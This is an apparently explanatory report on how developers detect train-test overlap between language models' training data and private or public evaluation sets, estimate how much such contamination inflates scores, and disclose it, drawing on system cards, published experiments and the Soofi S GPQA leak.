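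As Anthropic added flagged problems back, the earlier models' pass rates fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. But a more capable model would also do better on hard problems, so the pattern doesn't show whether Mythos Preview memorized any.

The auditor's main weakness is that it looks for copied patches, so it may not flag a model that has memorized which file to change, and roughly how, but writes the fix differently. Anthropic also cites gains on internal benchmarks that it says are not in any training corpus, but does not explain in its discussion of contamination how it checked this.

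A developer with a private set can measure how often such an auditor raises false alarms by running it on tasks that staff wrote, along with their reference answers, after the last training data were collected. Any flag on those tasks must be a mistake. If the auditor flags 12% of the older tasks and 10% of the new ones, most of the flags on the older tasks probably reflect the model's ordinary skill.

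### Changing a detail of the item

In a variant test, the developer changes an item so that the correct answer changes but the difficulty stays about the same, then compares scores on the original and new versions. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized answers should do worse on the new version. If the model gives the old answer to the new version, it is probably remembering it, as with the edited speed-limit sign described earlier.

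Anthropic ran a variant test for Mythos Preview on CharXiv Reasoning, a public benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered out training samples with matching images, but a text search showed that most of the question-answer pairs were still in the pretraining data. Staff then rewrote 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

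This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Since all three models improved, the new versions were probably a little easier, which would hide a modest benefit from memorization. None of the three is a safe baseline, because their developers may all have trained on CharXiv. The sample was also only 100 items, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for a score near 86%, the score Mythos Preview reached on the full benchmark without tools.

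A private set makes the comparison easier because other companies' models probably weren't trained on it, unless those companies stored the items from earlier test runs. If those models score as well on the new versions of the items as on the originals, but the developer's own model drops eight points, the drop is probably due to contamination.

Good variants cannot be written for some tests. Anthropic found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on material such as university exams and textbooks, in Mythos Preview's training data, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Staff could easily write variants of similar difficulty for only a few of the questions, such as those about charts, and these variants would not have represented the whole test. Anthropic left the MMMU-Pro score out of the card because it could not tell how much the overlap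 mattered.

### Changing the picture

For vision-language models, a developer can keep the question and change the picture instead. Park and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately contaminated, so they knew the correct result in advance. They fine-tuned the open models LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on the test items of MMStar and RealWorldQA for one to three passes. Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that require the image.

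Each variant changes the picture so that a different answer option, picked at random, is correct. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of such a picture, and an image generator drew it, using the outlines of the original to keep the same composition. People discarded any result without one clear answer, which left 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA items and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar. The test flags a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the new pictures than on the originals.

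| Model | Passes over MMStar | Original pictures | New pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | One | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Three | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | One | 78.4% | 71.3% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |

The contaminated models in the table were trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The test classified fully fine-tuned models the same way. It also detected models trained on paraphrased questions. After three passes over a paraphrased version of RealWorldQA, LLaVA scored 59.1% on the original pictures and 38.9% on the new ones.

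The uncontaminated models did much better on the new pictures, which were often easier. In one, the generator enlarged a road sign that had been barely legible. Easier pictures make false alarms unlikely, but they could also hide mild contamination. If an uncontaminated model would gain 31 points, a model that gains only 15 is suspicious, yet the rule would pass it. An uncontaminated model is therefore useful for comparison, even though the method does not require one.

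The signal was weakest in the most realistic experiment. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into about 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA for one pass over the combined data. The model scored 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the new ones, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The clean model scored 52.1% on the originals. A single exposure seems to have done little to raise the score, and it left only a small difference for the test to detect.

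Older tests were less reliable on the same models. One makes each item easier by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. A clean model should then improve more than one that relies on memory. When a drop in score was taken as the sign of contamination, this test missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA on MMStar.

Real photographs may work better than generated images for a private set. Park and colleagues also used NaturalBench, which has pairs of photographs with different answers to the same question. They trained LLaVA on one half of the pairs and tested it on both. Without this training, the model scored about 66% on each half, so the halves were about equally hard. After three passes of full fine-tuning, it scored 98.6% on the half it had seen and 53.1% on the other. The owner of the fruit-stall item could do the same by photographing the stall again with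 new prices, which also avoids image generators' trouble with text. The method works only when the answer depends on the picture.

### Switching off tools, reasoning or the image

Another approach is to take away what the model should need and see how many questions it still gets right. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview with BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic knew that some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the pretraining data, but it had no easy way to identify them. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools and reasoning, and still scored 24.0% with both switched off.

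The model deduced some of those answers. Even with its separate reasoning mode off, it sometimes wrote more than 5,000 tokens, working through the possibilities using facts it had already learned. Among the shorter transcripts, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic calls "likely a better upper bound" on memorization of the benchmark. The true figure could be lower, because the model may have learned some of the facts from ordinary web pages, or higher, if it has memorized other answers but produces them only when a search result prompts it. The 15.1% is also not an estimate of how much contamination raised the reported score, since the model might have found many of the same answers by searching.

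The equivalent test for a vision-language model leaves out the picture. Without images, the clean LLaVA scored 19.4% on MMStar, and five of the six contaminated versions scored higher. The sixth, which had three passes of full fine-tuning, scored 8.7%, so the test missed it. A developer also has to know what a clean model scores without the picture, because people can guess some answers from the question alone.

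The most useful items in an in-house set are those that nobody could answer from general knowledge. If a model gives the correct number of children's bikes the bicycle retailer sold in the third quarter without being shown the sales chart, the figure was probably in its training data. A correct answer is weaker evidence when the question only asks which of the four quarters fits, because a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

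### Comparing older and newer items

Test items that did not exist when the training data were collected cannot have leaked into that data. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports two tests of this kind. The first is the USA Mathematical Olympiad held on March 21–22, after Anthropic had collected "almost all" of the training data. The model scored 99.8% on it at three of its effort settings. The model also scored 78.5% on a set of 71 problems taken from mathematics papers in March and April.

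These scores are good evidence of ability, but they do not show whether an older test has leaked. To check for a leak, the developer needs older and newer items of the same kind. If scores drop on items written after the training cutoff, the earlier items may have leaked, or the newer ones may be harder. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to separate the two explanations. If the newer items are harder, scores should drop at the same point for all the models, while a leak should produce a drop only in models that could have been trained on the older items.

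A private set that grows over time suits this test if the developer has recorded the date of each item. The cutoff is the latest date of any training data, including product logs and reinforcement-learning tasks, which may be months newer than the web pages. The date of an item's source material also matters, because a new coding task may rely on an old fix.

### Statistical membership tests

A membership test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to a text's tokens to estimate whether the model trained on that text. The basic version treats high probabilities as evidence of training, but a model can also assign high probabilities to simple or formulaic text it has never seen.

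*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC, a contamination test that measures the average log-probability of a test item's tokens with and without another item from the same set placed in front. If the set is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the log-probability by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the set, the extra item adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorized.

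CoDeC score = (items whose log-probability falls after another item) ÷ (all items)

Zawalski and colleagues tested this on models whose training data they knew. A dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% with the basic version. They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so it helps to compare several models on the same set. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

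An outside evaluation, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, and the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. One experiment used four collections of text to test whether CoDeC could distinguish the part used for training from the part held back. CoDeC flagged both parts every time. The original CoDeC study had mostly made an easier comparison, between training data and quite different datasets published later.

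This is a serious problem for an in-house evaluation set, because the training data may resemble it by design. If the same annotators write test items and practice tasks in the same format, CoDeC could give the test a high contamination score even if no item has leaked. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that training on closely related data can raise the score in this way.

Dataset inference may suit a private set better. It combines several membership scores for the suspect items and checks whether they are higher, on average, than the scores for items that the model has certainly not seen. The two groups have to be alike in every other way. When Zarzecki and colleagues used well-matched groups, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. With less closely matched groups, it wrongly concluded that a model had trained on two public benchmarks. Outsiders rarely have a matched group, but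 a developer can create one by writing twice as many items as it needs, dividing them at random by source, and locking one half away.

Small leaks remain hard to detect. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share of a test that a membership test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

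smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of test items, and *e* is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5, about 35% of a 200-item set would have to leak for the test to detect the leak, or about 16% of a 1,000-item set. These figures assume plenty of unseen items for comparison. With only 200 unseen items, the 35% rises to about 50%. The formula is a rough guide, and it failed in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues checked the small samples it recommended. They advise simulating the planned test instead. If 12 of a developer's 200 private items have leaked, a membership test will probably miss the leak, so a negative result would not show that the set is clean.

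Later training can also hide a leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning weakened the signals membership tests rely on, but the scores stayed inflated.

Most commercial models give outsiders few or no token probabilities, which is a further obstacle to testing them. Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared tests that use only the text a model produces, and found that none did much better than chance. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, got much better results with a version of CoDeC that needs no probabilities. It has the model predict single tokens, with and without related text in front, and counts how often the extra text makes the prediction right or wrong. On open models with known training data,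 it separated seen from unseen datasets almost as well as the original CoDeC.

The method mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered conversationally instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text that was probably in the training data scored about the same as text from 2026. The method also requires supplying the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models.

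### Choosing tests for a private set

The developer has the evaluation items, the model and at least some of the training data, so it can run any of these tests. Which one is best depends on the kind of items in the set.

| Test | Private items it suits | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Long, distinctive text or code | A questioning model on its own machines |
| Working compared with answer | Problems with one definite result | The model's full written reasoning |
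| Variants | Items with a detail that staff can change | A model that has not seen the set |
| New pictures | Questions that depend on the image | New photographs or redrawn charts |
| Tools, reasoning or image off | Facts that are not general knowledge | A clean model's score under the same conditions |
| Older and newer items | Sets that grow over time | Dates for the items, their sources and all training data |
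| Dataset inference | Sets with hundreds of items | A matched group of unseen items |

Variants are a good first test for a small set because they can reveal a benefit from contamination even if the model cannot recite anything. Recitation is more useful when the reference answers may have leaked without the questions, as may have happened with the Cursor codebase. The developer can give the model the start of an engineer's fix and check whether it continues with the same comments and variable names. OpenAI's approach of having one model question another would also work, but the questioning model sees the reference answers, so the developer should not run it on another company's service without the safeguards described earlier.

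Someone without the evaluation items can do very little to test for overlap. An outsider could ask Grok 4.5 to recite CursorBench tasks, but could not tell a real task from an invented one. Writing variants, removing pictures and running membership tests all require the original items. The nearest substitute is to write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the developer's model keeps its lead over competing models. If the lead disappears, the private items may have leaked, or the new tasks may test something different.

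## How much overlap raises a reported score

Once a developer knows which test items were in the training data, it can estimate how much they raised the score:

inflation = *c* × (accuracy on the seen items − accuracy the model would have had on them unseen),

where *c* is the contaminated share of the test. The share and the accuracy on the seen items come straight from the search and the test results. The developer has to estimate the remaining quantity, because it rarely has a second model that differs only in not having seen the items. Cursor could not put a number on Grok 4.5's advantage on CursorBench, for example.

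If a private set of 400 items contains 24 contaminated ones, *c* is 6%. A model that gets 95% of those and 60% of the rest right scores 62.1%. The simplest estimate assumes that it would also have got 60% of the contaminated items right if it had never seen them, so the inflation is 0.06 × (95 − 60), or 2.1 points.

The 2.1-point inflation is slightly less than the standard error of the score, which is about 2.4 points for 400 items, but it could easily reverse a close ranking of two models if only one has seen the leaked items. When both models answer the same items, much of the sampling error cancels, since an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. The inflation doesn't cancel, because it raises only one model's score.

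The formula also gives the most that a small leak can add to a score. If the model would have scored 60% without the leak, a perfect score on the 24 leaked items would add 0.06 × 40, or 2.4 points. Three leaked items could add at most 0.3 points.

### When the leaked items are easier

The simple estimate is wrong if the leaked items are easier or harder than the rest. For instance, an item adapted from a standard textbook exercise is more likely to be online and more likely to be routine. The developer can check for a difference in difficulty by comparing scores on the leaked items and the rest for a model that was not trained on the set, perhaps one from another company.

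| | 24 leaked items | Other 376 items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Model that never saw the set | 75% | 58% | 17 points |

The second model also does better on the 24 items, by 17 points, so those items are probably easier. That leaves 18 of the 35 points due to exposure, which inflates the overall score by 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points. Without the leak, the developer's model would probably have scored about 77% on those items and 61.0% on the whole set. Statisticians call this comparison difference-in-differences.

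A study of how often to repeat scarce training data, *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), shows how large the correction can be. The team measured how well small models predicted two kinds of held-out text, one clean and one that overlapped heavily with the training data. After one pass over the data, a 50-million-parameter model's loss, or prediction error, was 0.129 lower on the overlapping text. A model that had never trained on those data still had a gap of 0.074, so more than half of the difference may have had nothing to do with exposure. After 48 passes the gap was 0.579, and the same correction hardly mattered. (The comparison is rougher for the one-pass model, because the team matched the control's total training to the 48-pass run.)

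A control based on a few items is imprecise. With 24 leaked items, one more correct answer raises a model's accuracy on them by about four points. The 18-point estimate has a standard error of around 10, so the reported score could plausibly be inflated by nothing or by as much as about 2.3 points.

Controls can also contradict each other. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, the study of brain scans, tested two image-text models that had not trained on the scans. The one trained on medical images scored 3.5 points higher on the leaked images than on the others, while the general-purpose one scored 10.1 points lower. The team could not tell whether the leaked images were easier or harder, and abandoned the comparison. A developer should therefore use several control models, preferably about as capable as its own, and check that they agree. Rewriting the leaked items, as in the variant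 tests, gives another estimate of accuracy on unseen items.

### Experiments that planted test items

A more direct way to measure inflation is to train the same model with and without the test items. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) did this for translation in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*. They searched their pretraining data for the public WMT 2023 translation tests and dropped the test examples they found there. They then trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. To save compute, they started the contaminated versions from partway through the clean run and replaced a little of the later data with test examples.

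For each model size, the study tested 42 combinations. Each inserted the original sentence, its translation, or both, in 1, 10 or 100 copies, at different points in training. The results were measured in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference.

When the training data included both the test sentences and their translations, the larger model's score rose by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by about 9. Training on translated sentences also helps a model learn to translate, so some of this gain could have been real improvement. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on WMT 2024, which they had not added to the training data. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated tests than on WMT 2024, so most of it did not carry over. Each condition had only one training run, so the averages are more reliable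 than the results for any one language.

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) instead fine-tuned several open models on general instructions mixed with items from one of two public benchmarks, the knowledge test MMLU or TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For comparison, they trained clean versions on the same number of examples without any test items. The results below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on each leaked item three times.

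| Test items | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, contaminated | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items, original wording | 57.6% | 92.1% | 47.4% | 98.6% |
| Leaked items, reworded | 56.5% | 90.1% | 46.7% | 98.1% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 54.9% | 66.9% | 45.2% | 92.8% |

Rewording the test questions made almost no difference. The leak of the original questions into training raised Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU by 34.5 points when the test used the original wording and by 33.6 points when it used paraphrases. The effect is probably similar when the paraphrases are in the training data and the originals are in the test, so paraphrases that a text search misses could inflate a score nearly as much as exact copies. These gains came from heavy exposure, though, since the model saw each item three times in a short final stage of training.

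The leak also raised scores on items that had not leaked, by 12.0 points on MMLU and 47.6 on TruthfulQA. In TruthfulQA, the model may have learned to pick whichever option contradicts a popular belief. The formula counts only the effect on leaked items, so it misses these gains. A developer who compared the leaked and unleaked TruthfulQA items would find a gap of 5.8 points and might conclude that the leak had done little, although the model had gained about 50 points on both. A control model from another company wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would show only that the two groups of items were about equally hard. To detect the gain, the developer would need a version of its own model trained without the leak, or a different test of the same skill. An in-house set is especially at risk if all its items follow one template.

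The third experiment concerns models that grade image captions. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited several graders trained on human ratings of captions, including one called Pearl. Pearl's training set contained about two-thirds of the samples in a public test called Polaris, almost always with the same ratings. When the researchers retrained Pearl without the duplicates, its agreement with human rankings on Polaris fell from 61.3 to 57.6, out of a maximum of 100.

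The drop was 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and 1.2 on samples with new images, so about 5.2 points were specific to the duplicates. The rest could have come from having less training data. When the researchers instead removed an equal number of similar samples that were not in any test, Pearl kept its whole advantage on the duplicates.

### What makes the effect larger

Leaking the answer along with the question matters most in pretraining. Kocyigit and colleagues found that planting only the original sentences or only the translations raised scores slightly and inconsistently. Planting both as separate, unlinked texts raised scores more than planting the translations alone, and planting them together in the test's format raised scores the most. A developer short of time should therefore look first for training documents that contain both a private question and its answer. In reinforcement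 learning, where the model can practice on a leaked task, the question alone may be enough.

Leaked test samples also inflate scores more when they are repeated in training. In the translation study, average inflation grew with the number of copies when both the source and target text had leaked. In the captioning audit, the gap between Pearl's contaminated and clean versions on duplicated samples widened during training from 2.5 to 10.4 points, or about two points with each pass over the data. On the other samples, all the versions stayed within half a point of each other.

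A second grader, DENEB, gained less than one point from the duplicates in its training set. One reason is that this set stored each duplicated caption once, while Pearl's stored each an average of 6.4 times, once per human rating. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on each set, the duplicates added 8.4 points with Pearl's set and 3.2 with DENEB's. A much simpler model gained only 2.1 points from Pearl's duplicates, so the effect also depends on how much a model can memorize.

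Larger language models tend to gain more from overlap. In the translation study, the average inflation was 2.5 times as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 1-billion one. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that distinguished memorizing test examples from exploiting them, which means using what was memorized to score higher. Exploitation increased with both model size and repetition. Today's leading models are much larger than any in these experiments, so they may gain more from the same leak than the published figures suggest. But Kocyigit and colleagues caution that the trend may not continue beyond the sizes they tested.

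Overlap also raises a score only if the model has some relevant skill and room to improve. The translation models gained nothing from leaked examples in Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which the researchers had left out of the rest of the training data. Even with 100 copies of the examples, scores stayed below two BLEU points. Among the languages in the rest of the training data, gains were larger for translation out of English, where models trained without the leaked examples were weaker. A model that would get 95% of a private set right without overlap can gain at most five percentage points.

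The effect of overlap on a score depends on when it occurs in training, because models forget. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) planted benchmark questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then trained it on about 15 times the amount of data usually considered efficient for its size. The model's advantage on the planted questions shrank as training continued. In a related experiment, even 12 repetitions of a question could stop having a significant effect on accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the work with a 1-billion-parameter model and found that the model almost completely forgot minor contamination. A single copy of a test item on a web page may therefore add nothing to the final score if it appears early enough in training.

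But developers can't count on a model forgetting leaked test data. When Kocyigit and colleagues planted 100 copies of a German-English test early in training, the larger model's score jumped to about 70 BLEU and was still around 40 after another 100,000 training steps. Planting the copies later caused a smaller jump but more inflation at the end of training. Spreading them throughout training, as shuffling web data normally would, caused the most. A leak in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is more worrying than one in early pretraining, because little training follows in which the model could forget it.

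### When removing the overlap changes little

Most developers can't afford to train a large model twice, but they can remove the contaminated items from the test and score the same model on the rest, known as the clean subset. In the example above, the score would fall from 62.1% to 60.0%. This 2.1-point drop equals the simple estimate, so it needs the same correction for difficulty.

In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) rescored a 654-million-parameter model that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and vehicles. They searched the pretraining data with weighted 5-grams and the fine-tuning data with embeddings. A language model and then people checked the embedding matches.

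| Public benchmark | All items | Clean subset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 76.9 | −1.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 37.6 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 49.4 | 49.7 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 42.1 | 43.1 | +1.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 45.0 | 47.3 | +2.3 |

The changes on three other benchmarks were 0.6 points or less. Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect on their results, since most scores moved by less than 2.5 points. This is reasonable evidence that the copies they found did not have a large effect. It is weaker evidence about how much the model had memorized, because the report does not give the number of items removed or the scores of a control model. The 1.7-point drop on GSM8K could mean that the model scored 34 points higher on leaked items that made up 5% of the test, or 3.4 points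 higher on leaked items that made up half of it.

The rise on MBPP after removing the flagged problems does not rule out inflation either. Suppose those problems were so hard that a model that had not seen them would solve 20%, and this model solved 35% because it had seen them. Its score would be inflated, but removing the problems would raise it because 35% is below its average of 45%.

Rescoring also depends on how many of the leaked items the search finds. If the search in the 400-item example had found only 12 of the 24 leaked items, the other 12 would remain in the supposedly clean subset. The IronLLM search for reworded items covered only the fine-tuning data, so paraphrases in the pretraining data could still be affecting the clean scores.

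Chai and colleagues make the same point about imperfect detectors and propose correcting the model's behavior instead. Their method slightly alters the numbers that represent each question, so that the model answers more like an earlier version with less exposure to the test. Llama 3's accuracy on leaked MMLU items fell from 92.1% to 74.1%, still far above the clean model's 57.6%. On the reworded items it fell to 53.7%, slightly below the clean model.

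Rescoring a model without flagged test items can give a different estimate of contamination's effect than retraining it without flagged documents. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes selecting training documents whose vocabulary resembled that of seven public benchmarks. Models trained on these documents beat models trained on randomly chosen ones, and the team checked whether leaked test items explained the advantage. Dropping the flagged test items changed the advantage by at most 0.05 points. Removing the flagged documents, selecting again and retraining a 1.34-billion-parameter model cut it from 4.13 to 3.40 points. Contamination might therefore account for up to about a fifth of the advantage, although some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs, and the removed documents may also have taught the model something useful.

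The brain-scan study shows most clearly that a score can stay stable despite heavy overlap. In the most widely used collection it examined, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-identical copy in the training data. The team trained nine kinds of image classifier. When it removed those images from the test, average accuracy rose by 0.9 points and the best classifier stayed at 95.0%.

The test was still badly flawed. Of the 201 test images that the team could trace to a patient, 192 had another scan of the same patient in the training data. A search for copies would miss these pairs because the pictures are different. The scans with and without tumors also came from different sources, and a simple program given only details such as image dimensions and file size could tell the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy. A classifier could score well by recognizing the source of a scan,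 without being able to recognize a tumor.

In-house sets can have the same flaws. A developer might remove every copied photograph of the fruit stall from its test but keep others from the same morning, with the same prices. Grouping items by source before splitting them, as described earlier, prevents this. Or one contractor might have supplied all the items whose answer is "yes", at an unusual resolution. A simple program given only file details would expose this in minutes.

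### Choosing checkpoints and data with a contaminated set

An inflated score misleads readers, and it can also lead the developer to build a worse model, because developers use in-house sets to decide which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to keep and how to mix the training data. If every candidate has had the same exposure to the leaked items, the inflation may largely cancel. But exposure often differs, since a later checkpoint has had more passes over the data, and two mixtures may include different amounts of the source that contains the leak.

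Suppose the developer with the 400-item set compares two checkpoints.

| | 24 leaked items | Other 376 items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 75% | 60% | 60.9% |
| Later checkpoint | 100% | 59% | 61.5% |

Choosing between versions of a model by a score inflated by overlap can favor a later version that is worse on everything except the items it has memorized. In the captioning audit, Pearl improved on the duplicated samples with every pass and stayed flat on the others, so choosing a version by its Polaris score would have favored longer training for no real benefit. Pearl's developers instead used separate validation data, on which the versions from one run differed by at most 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting choice, and therefore the amount of inflation in any one run, "close to arbitrary".

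A contaminated evaluation set can also distort the choice of training data. If a website contains some of the test items, models trained on more of that website will score higher. The developer may then increase the website's share of the mixture in place of more useful data. The leaked items will also appear more often in training, which inflates the next score further.

These experiments did not measure how much a leak harms the final model in this way. The nearest evidence comes from *Lexical Imprint*, which also tested two existing methods for choosing training data that resembles a target set of benchmarks. Both could raise scores on the target benchmarks while lowering scores on other tests. With one collection of web pages and a 1.34-billion-parameter model, one of them, DSIR, raised the average on seven target tests from 59.1% to 60.2%, while the average on four other tests fell from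 42.6% to 41.1%. That fall is close to the variation between training runs, but scores on the other tests fell in all four settings tested. *Lexical Imprint* traced part of the problem to a bias in how DSIR scores documents of different lengths. The paper's own selection method raised the target scores without lowering the others, so fitting data to a test doesn't always do harm. None of this involved deliberately leaked items, but a leak would give a developer a similar reason to favor data that helps mainly with the test.

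Contamination can also hide a weakness. Suppose 40 of the 400 items test chart reading, and all 24 leaked items are among them. If the model would get 60% of the chart-reading items right without the leak, but gets 95% of the leaked ones right, its chart-reading score is 81%. The overall score rises by only 2.1 points, but the team would probably decide that chart reading needs no more work. This matters because Xpeng's team, like many others, uses test results to find gaps in a model's abilities and then adds training data to fill them.

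Dropping the leaked items from the published score corrects the number but doesn't change the decisions the developer has already made. If the developer kept each candidate model's answers, it can rescore them without those items, with no new training, and see whether it would have chosen differently. If the choice between two data mixtures changes, the developer can at least use the better one for its next model.

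## What reports disclose, and how to judge an in-house score

Readers of a technical report have to judge an in-house score from whatever the developer chose to publish, which is often very little.

### How many developers report overlap

A 2024 count shows how little developers disclosed even about public benchmarks. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang and colleagues examined the main model of each of 30 developers, using the latest one with benchmark results published before September 1, 2024. They read the papers, technical reports and company websites, and searched them for the terms "contamination", "overlap" and "gram".

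A model passed if its training data were public, or if the developer had published overlap figures for the tests it reported and clearly explained the method. Filtering test items out before training counted as reporting an overlap of zero. The researchers contacted every developer whose model had failed and gave them a chance to add information.

Nine of the 30 models passed. Four had open training data, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Apple's models and Writer's Palmyra) had published their methods and results. Three of the nine developers supplied the information only after the researchers contacted them. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method, and the remaining 20 developers had published no analysis.

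This standard was easy to meet, since the researchers did not assess whether a method worked. Anthropic did not meet it in 2024 but probably would with its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, even though its filters missed rephrased AIME questions.

Zhang and colleagues want developers who report results on a public test set to publish their training data, figures on its overlap with the test set, or both. They cite GPT-4 as an example of what can go wrong otherwise. OpenAI had reported a leading score on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Someone later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The researchers also tried to get developers to measure overlap with the same tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the idea did not spread, which the researchers attribute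 to a lack of incentives.

Their request does not cover private test sets. They note that unless the owner shares a private set with a trustworthy third party, everyone else has to rely on one organization's judgment that the test is valid.

### What recent reports include

Several developers that failed in 2024 have since described their methods, including Microsoft for phi-4, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5 and NVIDIA for Nemotron 3.5. The amount of detail still varies a lot.

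| Model | Training data searched | Matches reported | Score without the matched items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Training corpus", no stages named | No count | Not given |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Post-training data; mid-training data for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench only | 20,671 samples | Not needed, since NVIDIA removed the samples before training |
| K2-Horizon | Pretraining data | 88,625 documents | Not needed for the 18 tests whose matches the team removed |
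| IronLLM | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | No count of test items | Given for eight public benchmarks |

If a developer removed training data that matched its evaluation set before training, readers need to know how many copies the search probably missed. NVIDIA estimated this by planting altered questions.

Few reports name an in-house set among the tests they searched for in their training data. Microsoft and NVIDIA each name one, but NVIDIA gives no separate count for its set.

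Some developers go further and publish training data. *K2-Horizon* comes with its pretraining data, and NVIDIA says in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* that it is releasing pretraining and post-training datasets. Anyone can then search the data, but only for test items they already have.

| | Public test items | Private test items |
|---|---|---|
| **Public training data** | Anyone can search | Whoever holds the items can search |
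| **Private training data** | Only the developer can search | The developer can search if it holds the items; otherwise nobody can without cooperation |

Most in-house results belong in the bottom right cell, with one company holding both the data and the items.

Disclosure can also become less prominent over time. Anthropic gave decontamination its own section in the Opus 4.5 card and examined contamination at length in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Three later cards, for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, list no such section in their contents, although Anthropic may discuss the subject under individual benchmarks. All three list websites that Anthropic blocked during tests involving web search, but blocking does not affect answers the model learned in training.

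In the introductions to these cards, Anthropic says only that it cleaned the training data with methods "including deduplication and classification", so readers can't tell from this whether it compared the data with any test. It may well have kept using the same filters without describing them.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, open training data allowed outsiders to find a serious mistake within two weeks of the release of Soofi S, a German and English language model with about 30 billion parameters. A consortium of German research institutes and companies built the model with government funding. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source of the model's roughly 27 trillion training tokens.

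One small source, QA-base, was supposed to contain reworded training questions from 25 public benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers are free to train on, and a test split. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels its single split "train" by default. The program that built QA-base selected data by label, so the dataset included rewordings of GPQA test questions in English and machine-translated German. Some of these questions came from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the test.

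People outside the project noticed the questions while looking through the published dataset. The developers confirmed the mistake and checked the rest of QA-base. Three other tests, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, had entered the same way, but the developers had not reported scores on them.

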